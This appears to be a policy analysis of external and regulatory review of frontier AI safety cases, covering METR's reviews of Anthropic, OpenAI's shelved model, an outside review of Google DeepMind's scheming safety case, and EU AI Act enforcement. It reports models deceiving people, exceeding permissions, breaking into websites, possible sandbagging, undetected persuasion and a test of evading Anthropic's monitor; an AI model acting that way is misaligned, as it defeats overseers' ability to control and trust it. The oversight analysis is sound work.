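The same problem was more serious in METR's next review, which examined the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the company's evidence did not establish it, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own later tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

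Anthropic had again relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating it completely. Anthropic planned changes to the section, but the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

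METR endorsed the conclusion about the level of risk all three times, but its view of the evidence varied. It thought the pilot's evidence was mostly adequate, found several weak claims in the Opus 4.6 report, and rejected the February section's evidence as insufficient. The reports cover different subjects, so these judgments don't show a clear trend. They do suggest that a developer should publish separate verdicts on the risk and on the argument, as METR does, because a weak argument that happens to reach the right answer may fail for the next model.

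METR has also tested some safeguards directly. METR (2026) reports that the employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026, acting in place of a model, got past it with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the employee's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, so METR thought that current models would find it very hard to evade the system. The safeguard thus depends on models writing down their plans, an assumption that METR's checklist had questioned a year earlier.

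### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. It ran to 186 pages and raised the company's rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the company's individual claims still supported a "very low" rating, but that it chose the higher one because it had become less certain of those claims.

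The report disclosed several failures. An automated filter covering chemical and biological weapons had a gap that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. Some AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. The company had also again exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had failed to notice unintended internet access during a large set of tests, in which models broke into real websites three times. It discovered this only after the incident at OpenAI prompted a review of past records.

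Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, which it had no obvious commercial reason to reveal. The failures also show that internal checks can miss a problem for months. The renewed pressure on written reasoning is the most troubling failure, because METR had raised the same problem in 2025 and Anthropic had said it was moving away from the practice.

Under Anthropic's rules, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, could have requested an outside review. It had not done so when the company published the report. The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which raised the concern that developers who know how they will measure a model may end up training it to do well on the measurement. That is a reasonable criticism, but a model reviewing a report about the risks of Claude models is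 no substitute for an outside reviewer, who could have started by asking how each failure had escaped notice and what the company had done to prevent another.

### How independent the internal team is

In a talk given under an earlier version of the company's policy, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the Stress-Testing Team's leader described his team as the second line of defence. It looks for flaws in the work of the first line, the people who test models and build safeguards. He said the team's feedback informs decisions by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy.

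That gives the team access to the people who decide, but no veto. A peer reviewer at a British nuclear site also can only advise, but the operator's internal overseers may have to agree before a new plant starts up. Anthropic's reviewers had no comparable hold point in the pilot. Opus 4 had gone on sale in May 2025, three months before the authors finished their main draft, so even a damning review could not have delayed its release. Anthropic also planned to publish the Opus 4.6 report after launch. A right to object would be more useful if the reviewers had to finish their work before the release date.

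The team specialises in model organisms, the deliberately flawed models that Anthropic used as evidence that its audits work. This makes its members unusually well qualified to judge that evidence, but it also gives them a professional stake in the method. METR, which had no such stake, thought Anthropic had overstated what trials with these models could show. Ideally, the internal team would explain the experiments and an outside reviewer would judge how strongly they support Anthropic's claim.

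The strongest sign of independence is that Anthropic published the team's review, with some redactions, and gave METR the full text. At Boeing, an authorised representative's worries about flight-control software never reached the FAA. Publication makes it harder for managers to ignore a criticism quietly. But it can also encourage reviewers to soften their language, since they know competitors and journalists will read the review.

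METR asked whether any employee had reported wrongdoing connected with the pilot report. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches of its scaling policy related to sabotage. As Boeing's survey on undue pressure showed, a lack of reports is reassuring only if employees trust the reporting system. METR's single interview was not enough to establish whether Anthropic's employees did.

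No regulator took part in these reviews or could compel Anthropic to accept their findings. METR could get access only if the company invited it, and the internal team relied on its managers to respond.

### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's tests stopped a model's release, which none of the Anthropic reviews did. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

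OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, describes how the company decides whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence on the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework mainly covers abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, so it does not establish which of these people stopped a model for being deceptive.

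As at Anthropic, the reviewers advise and the chief executive decides. The board's power to overrule the chief executive is a useful addition if directors hear about disagreements in time. A public record of the advisory group's recommendations, and whether management followed them, would let outsiders judge the group's influence.

Shelving a model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that safety tests can change OpenAI's plans. It is much weaker evidence that the company's standard is high enough. Outsiders learned from the public statements that the model had failed and roughly how. To judge the decision, they would also need the pass mark, the scores, the test conditions and the results for earlier models. Without these, they can't tell whether a strict company rejected a slightly flawed model or a lax one rejected a dreadful model. They are also less likely to hear about a model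 that narrowly passed.

OpenAI has given outside reviewers access before. METR used an assurance checklist in its evaluation of GPT-5 and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A reviewer with similar access to GPT-6.1 Astra could have reported whether the tests were sound and whether the model's failures were new, even if OpenAI kept the details confidential.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from the release alone whether the company had corrected the faults in GPT-6.1, trained a substantially different model or changed the tests.

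## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case: a review from outside

Google DeepMind published much more of its reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro than OpenAI did about the model it shelved. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company released a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They also released their tests. Outside reviewers later spent three months on the argument and published their criticisms in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

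The reviewers worked mostly from public documents. Their position was much like that of a regulator that receives only a file, except that they had no legal powers. They could not compel the company to give them more, and the company had no duty to answer their criticisms or fix the problems they found.

### Two missing abilities

Google DeepMind made an inability argument, so its case did not depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro having good aims. The company reasoned that to cause severe harm, a model would have to hide its actions about as well as the most skilled humans can, which it called "top human-level stealth". The model would also need basic "situational awareness", the ability to know and use relevant facts about itself and its surroundings. The company ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two abilities.

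If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, so the argument still holds if the tests for one ability are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each set of tests leaves a 10% chance that the model has the ability being tested. If the two sets go wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that the model has both abilities is 1%. But a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". That would undermine both sets of tests at once, and the chance could stay close to 10%. Google DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but did not rule it out. The reviewers wanted the company to argue that the model lacked both abilities.

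### The team and its method

Six reviewers each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Such reviews are rare. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues listed the main research on safety cases for AI alignment and found that none of it had gone through formal peer review.

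The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021 for writing and examining safety cases. The developer lays out its claims, the evidence for them, and an explicit justification for each step from evidence to claim. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are facts or arguments that would undermine a claim. A case succeeds when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. To proceed with some doubts unresolved, the developer must estimate the risk they pose and explain why it accepts that risk.

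Bloomfield is also an author of the review, so he had a professional interest in showing that Assurance 2.0 works. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's praise of the method. It matters less for the individual criticisms, because readers can check most of them against the published safety case.

Like peer reviewers at British nuclear sites, the team set out to show that the system was unsafe. The members first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not adopt one another's opinions. On this first reading, they found that the case was incomplete and raised many of the problems that the team later described in detail. With closer contact with the developer, the reviewers could have sent the case back then and asked for what was missing. Instead, they spent part of their time reconstructing the case.

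### Scope, definitions and routes to harm

The reviewers first asked what the company was claiming and about what. The safety case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had said that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers replied that the company has to define the term until society does. They chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

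The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The argument was expected to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but the case did not specify what result would invalidate it sooner. Meanwhile, the company was working to improve its models' planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but could also make it better at scheming.

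Next, the team drew up its own model of the system, which had eleven parts, including the language model, its memory, its tools, its access permissions, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. A model that seems unaware of its situation in a short test might learn about it at work, from stored notes or from documents that employees give it.

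The reviewers then traced four routes to severe harm:

- A misaligned model weakens safety software, and a more capable successor exploits the gap.
- Employees rely on AI until they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to control.
- A misaligned model attacks directly.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake.

In one scenario for the last route, an AI coding agent changes server settings. The automatic checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and the new settings later cause an outage at Google Cloud that spreads to payment processors and hospitals. The model needs no stealth or situational awareness to cause this outage, but it also isn't scheming. The scenario therefore counts against the company's broadest claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but not against its narrower claim about scheming.

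### Defeaters and weak evidence

Two reviewers each took half the argument, looked for defeaters, and then criticised each other's work. The review lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already noted in its paper. For example, the company had acknowledged that a model might act too fast for people to supervise. On these points the reviewers mostly pressed the company about problems it already knew of. The company had said its case would still hold in the near future, but had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

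The reviewers found several of the new defeaters by reading the company's sources. Google DeepMind cited one paper to support the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, but that paper also describes ways for AI to go wrong without it. A diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that ordinary supervision works, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of unsupported assertion.

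To weigh the test results, two of the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the company's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time. A stealthy model might still fail half the time because the test also demands other skills. Someone who was 50% confident that the model lacks stealth should then be only about 66% confident after seeing it fail. If a stealthy model failed just 5% of the time, the same result would justify 95% confidence.

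The reviewers rated the evidence in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming, as the tests measured them, and weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported the company's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

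### Counter-cases

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that the safety case did not justify its conclusion. A counter-case is easier to make than the risk case Clymer and colleagues proposed, because it only has to show that the developer has not yet established that a system is safe, rather than that the system is dangerous.

One counterargument is that tests of a model's behaviour can never be enough on their own. Safety engineers typically want systems that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion independent, failure-free runs that resemble real use. No AI developer could do this, which is a good argument for also requiring other kinds of evidence.

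Another counter-case concerns Google DeepMind's comparison of its oversight of AI with its oversight of employees. The two differ because many copies of a model can share the same fault and produce more work than people can check. In one of the company's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

The remaining counter-case is about the organisation. Test scores for one version of a model do not establish that the next update is safe, or that anyone has the authority to stop a release.

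### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

The requirement for top human-level stealth depends on the claim that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reasoned that supervision had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill.

The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a sensitive system made a mistake that the ordinary controls failed to stop,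 even though no skilled concealment was involved.

CrowdStrike is a counterexample to the claim as the company worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

It is less clear whether the accidents also count against a claim about deliberate sabotage. They show that a dangerous change can get through a company's controls while looking like routine work. A saboteur could submit the same change without any extra stealth and later call it a mistake. But these accidents are the few that got through among a huge number of mostly harmless changes. A saboteur has to know in advance which flaw will get through, which takes knowledge of the company's systems, and a failed attempt may attract attention. The accidents therefore do little to weaken the requirement for situational awareness.

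Both accidents also did their damage quickly and visibly. A model corrupting safety research would have to stay hidden for months, and the CrowdStrike accident doesn't show how much stealth that requires. The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention briefly in an appendix, is a closer precedent, because a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the French bank billions of euros. The accidents are good reason to lower the stealth threshold for quick, one-off harm. The company's threshold may still be right for prolonged sabotage, though the company has offered little evidence for it.

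### What the documents could not settle

| Question | What public documents allowed |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the claims? | A full check of the logic |
| Are the key terms clear? | A full check, which found several undefined |
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | A full check |
| Do the tests measure the right abilities? | A judgement based on the published designs and results |
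| What system did employees actually use? | A reconstruction by the reviewers |
| Who used it, for what, and under what supervision? | Guesswork |
| Did the case influence a decision to release the model? | No answer |

It is unclear what decision the case was meant to support, and this affects how harshly to judge it. Google DeepMind cited it in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later called its approach to misalignment "exploratory". The reviewers listed 14 purposes the company might have had, from supporting a release to preventing regulation. They judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which would be too strict if the company meant it only as research. They recommend that developers state the purpose of a safety case, and that the company be listed as its author instead of individual employees, because the company is responsible for the release.

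Google DeepMind took only a small part in the review. Phuong clarified the main claim before the work began, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The paper does not report any comments from the company or changes in response. The early clarification was useful because it showed the reviewers that the broad wording was deliberate. The company had assumed that supervision would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so it is fair to cite accidents against the claim as worded.

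### What METR learned from inside four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside assessors much more access for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how its employees used and monitored AI.

METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected agents to become more capable of this within months.

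According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents were much weaker at stealth than at many engineering tasks, which partly supports what Google DeepMind had concluded about an earlier model. METR still thought the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but their weak stealth helped to rule out their hiding a large one from a company that was actively looking. METR also found, partly from incidents that the companies had reported to it privately, that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. The reviewers of the Gemini case had no comparable records.

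The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact private information, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. METR says it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were hard to defend and not very relevant to the risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A reader therefore learns more about the industry than about any one developer's safety case.

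### Assessors with a desk in the building

Charnock and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that embedded assessors see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and that companies give a specific reason for refusing any request. The assessors would examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, how it limits what those agents can do, and whether the models behave as intended. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would reply publicly, stating which recommendations it will adopt and how, much as the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms. Serious concerns would go to the board and, if it failed to act, to a government body.

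Such assessors could have answered several questions that the Gemini case's reviewers had to leave open. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is preparing to do this work itself.

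Anthropic has since started to try this. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto its findings.

METR reported results within weeks. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help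 other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know where they have to take METR's word.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR is therefore less able to force change, but its findings are no less useful.

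### If a regulator has only the file

A regulator in the reviewers' position could do all the work they did on logic, definitions and sources. It would save time by checking early for completeness and returning any case that does not identify the decision it supports, the harm it covers, the system and its users, and the conditions under which it expires. It should also write its own list of routes to harm before reading the developer's, and look for real events that contradict the main assumptions, such as the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures, which were both public knowledge.

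A regulator cannot tell from a safety case, even by reading it carefully, whether the monitoring was switched on or whether employees used the version the company tested. To check, it needs the power to demand logs and the record of the release decision, question staff, and run its own tests. Where the developer keeps evidence confidential, the safety case should at least disclose that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. A regulator without these powers should judge only whether the argument is sound and should not endorse the level of risk.

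An outside review also needs early access to the safety case. The reviewers took three months to assess a case that Google DeepMind expected to hold for four, and the case was eleven months old when they published their review.

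## The European Union: regulators reviewing AI companies' own risk reports

The reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case had to work mostly from what Google DeepMind had published. The European Commission's AI Office receives more complete documentation on the most capable AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had legal powers to demand more evidence, run its own tests on a model and require the company to withdraw it. The companies still write the risk assessments, and the EU's AI Act lets them release a model before the AI Office has agreed with their assessment.

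### Internal control for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which people use for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or policing. Under the original wording on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, most providers of these systems check their own work through a procedure called internal control. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, on springlex.netlify.app, lists the three checks involved. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compare its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirm that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product match the documentation.

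This is self-certification. Annex VI does not require the employees who do the checking to be independent of those who built the software, although European product law requires such independence of accredited in-house bodies.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an outside certification body (a notified body). A provider that has fully followed official European standards can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider followed only part of them, it must use a notified body. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules goes through the existing procedure for that product.

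The Commission can extend outside assessment to other high-risk systems, but must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will have little evidence about internal control for some time, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and aims to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

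### What a Model Report must argue

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

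In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice describing one way to meet these duties. Companies do not have to sign it, but those that decline must show they comply in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the part on systemic risk, which the Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

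Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report, which is in effect a safety case. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. The Gemini reviewers had found both the conditions and the decision unclear in Google DeepMind's document.

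The company also sets the standard it must meet. For each of the four dangers, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin in case its tests are weak or its safeguards fail. But its estimate of the risk can be as loose as "moderate". The AI Office has to judge whether the company's standard is strict enough as well as whether the model meets it, whereas a British nuclear inspector can compare a safety case with numerical targets.

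The evidence must include all test results relevant to the risks, how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to find rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples will show it. With 60 samples, the chance falls to about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so for the most important tests.

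The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, provided that the company sends an interim version containing its justification without delay. The public could therefore start using a model on 1 March 2027, three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report on 22 March. The company must update the report if an incident or a new ability undermines its argument, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

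These dates depend on market release, although a developer may use a model internally for months beforehand. The company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, and must finalise its general safety framework within four weeks of that notice. The AI Office can therefore know that a model exists well before it reads the argument that the model is safe.

### When outsiders must test the model

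The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test each model before release, with two exceptions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must foresee no materially different route to harm. The exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should not cover a model that advances the frontier, but the company itself decides whether a model qualifies, and the AI Office sees the reasons only in the Model Report.

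The second exception applies if the company searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. If it finds none, the company must treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code suggests allowing at least another 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company that wants outside testing should start looking at least eight weeks before launch.

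An evaluator must not depend on the company financially or let it control the conclusions. The definition does not mention fees, so it is unclear how much paid work would make an evaluator dependent. Under the Code, outsiders also only have to test the model, not judge the argument the company builds on the results. METR's most useful criticisms of Anthropic were about that argument, and a company could follow the Code without commissioning a similar review.

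After release, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. METR had no such protection when it reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 report.

### Inspecting the internal reviewers

The Code treats a company's internal checks as something the regulator should be able to examine, much as ONR does at nuclear sites. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs, and the Commission presumes that a company has organised itself properly if it assigns them as follows:

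| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board or an independent body |

This closely follows the Three Lines Model. The company must give all these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It should also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of good signs include anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's survey of its authorised staff would have been a warning under that test.

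The AI Office can check these arrangements in several ways. The company must describe in its safety framework who is responsible for what, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Each Model Report must describe the access and resources the internal testing team had. The company must also record its key risk decisions so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

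At least once a year, the company must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has been following it. If it finds failures that could recur, it must write a plan to fix them. The plan resembles a remedial-action report, but the Code sets no deadline for making the fixes and does not require the company to publish the plan or send it to the AI Office unprompted.

The biggest gap is that the Code does not require a Model Report to include reviews by the company's own staff, as it does for any available reports by outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. If an internal team objected to a release, the AI Office might read only management's account of the decision. The Office could close this gap by routinely asking for the internal reviewer's written opinion and management's reply.

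### From a request for information to a recall

The AI Office would make that request under Article 91. According to springlex.netlify.app's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request.

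If the information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It must first consult the board of national representatives that helps to oversee the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, model weights and all the access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

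The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This could make choosing experts difficult, because the people who know frontier models best have often learned about them through agreements with the developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude such people, but it allows the company to object to an expert and the Commission to end an appointment if serious doubts about independence arise.

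*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a company that ignores a request. In an urgent case, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. Companies therefore don't routinely need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, but the Office can stop a release if it learns of the danger in time.

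The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include breaking the Act, refusing access to a model, and giving incomplete or misleading information. A company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and it has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

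### The first four months

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The signatories in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

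The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

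The AI Office had more specific questions after two incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

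In September a Commission spokesman said that the providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). All the enforcement steps known by early December were requests for information. That is a reasonable pace for a regulator four months into the job, and it is little evidence of whether the Commission would be willing to order a recall.

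### Staff and expertise

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company that received a request. The FAA's understaffed Boeing office had slightly more people to supervise a single manufacturer.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 implementing the Act overall. They also wanted the Office to recruit as the UK's AI Security Institute does, by approaching leading researchers directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

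The Gemini review took about four person-months, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. Suppose that ten companies each file three Model Reports a year. Reading all 30 with the same care would take 120 person-months, or ten people working full-time. A unit of 36 could manage that, but it would have only 26 people left to test models, follow up incidents and prepare legal cases. If companies filed 200 reports a year, reading them alone would take about 67 people.

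The AI Office can get some help from the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel is useful for difficult technical questions, but it cannot replace permanent staff who follow the same company from one model to the next.

### The case that the review is too weak

Critics can point out that the company writes the argument, chooses the standard and releases the model before the regulator has had time to read the full report. The Code also does not require the AI Office to respond with a verdict. A weak report could go unread without the public knowing. Companies must publish a summary of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders will often be unable to check the argument.

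The AI Office may also learn of problems late. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. Yet *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

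A fine of 3% of turnover may not be a strong deterrent either. It equals about 11 days of revenue, and a company might value a few weeks' lead over its rivals more than that. Losing access to the European market would be a far more serious threat.

Prior approval would solve the timing problem but not the shortage of staff. If 36 people had to approve every model, they would either delay releases for months or approve reports they had not properly examined. A less labor-intensive improvement would be for the AI Office to receive each Model Report a few weeks before release and publish a short response. It could then use its emergency power in time to prevent harm.

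### The case that it is too burdensome

A signatory has to repeat much of its risk assessment as its models change, review its framework every year, and keep technical records for ten years after each release. This is probably modest extra work for the largest developers. Anthropic already writes long risk reports under its own policy, and the Code lets companies refer to material they have given the AI Office.

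The burden is harder to justify for companies with less advanced models. The chairs of the Code assumed when drafting it that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that a model above it should not be covered. Either change would also help the AI Office, which has too few staff to spend time on models that pose no unusual danger.

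Developers also have good reason to worry about giving outsiders their model weights. A stolen copy could help a competitor or a hostile government, and if the Commission has made the company switch off its logs, the company might never find out how the theft happened. The regulation allows the Commission to demand access to weights and the switching off of logs only as far as an evaluation needs, and the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. As a further safeguard, the Commission could keep its own record of what the evaluators did, hidden from the company during the tests but available to investigators after a leak.

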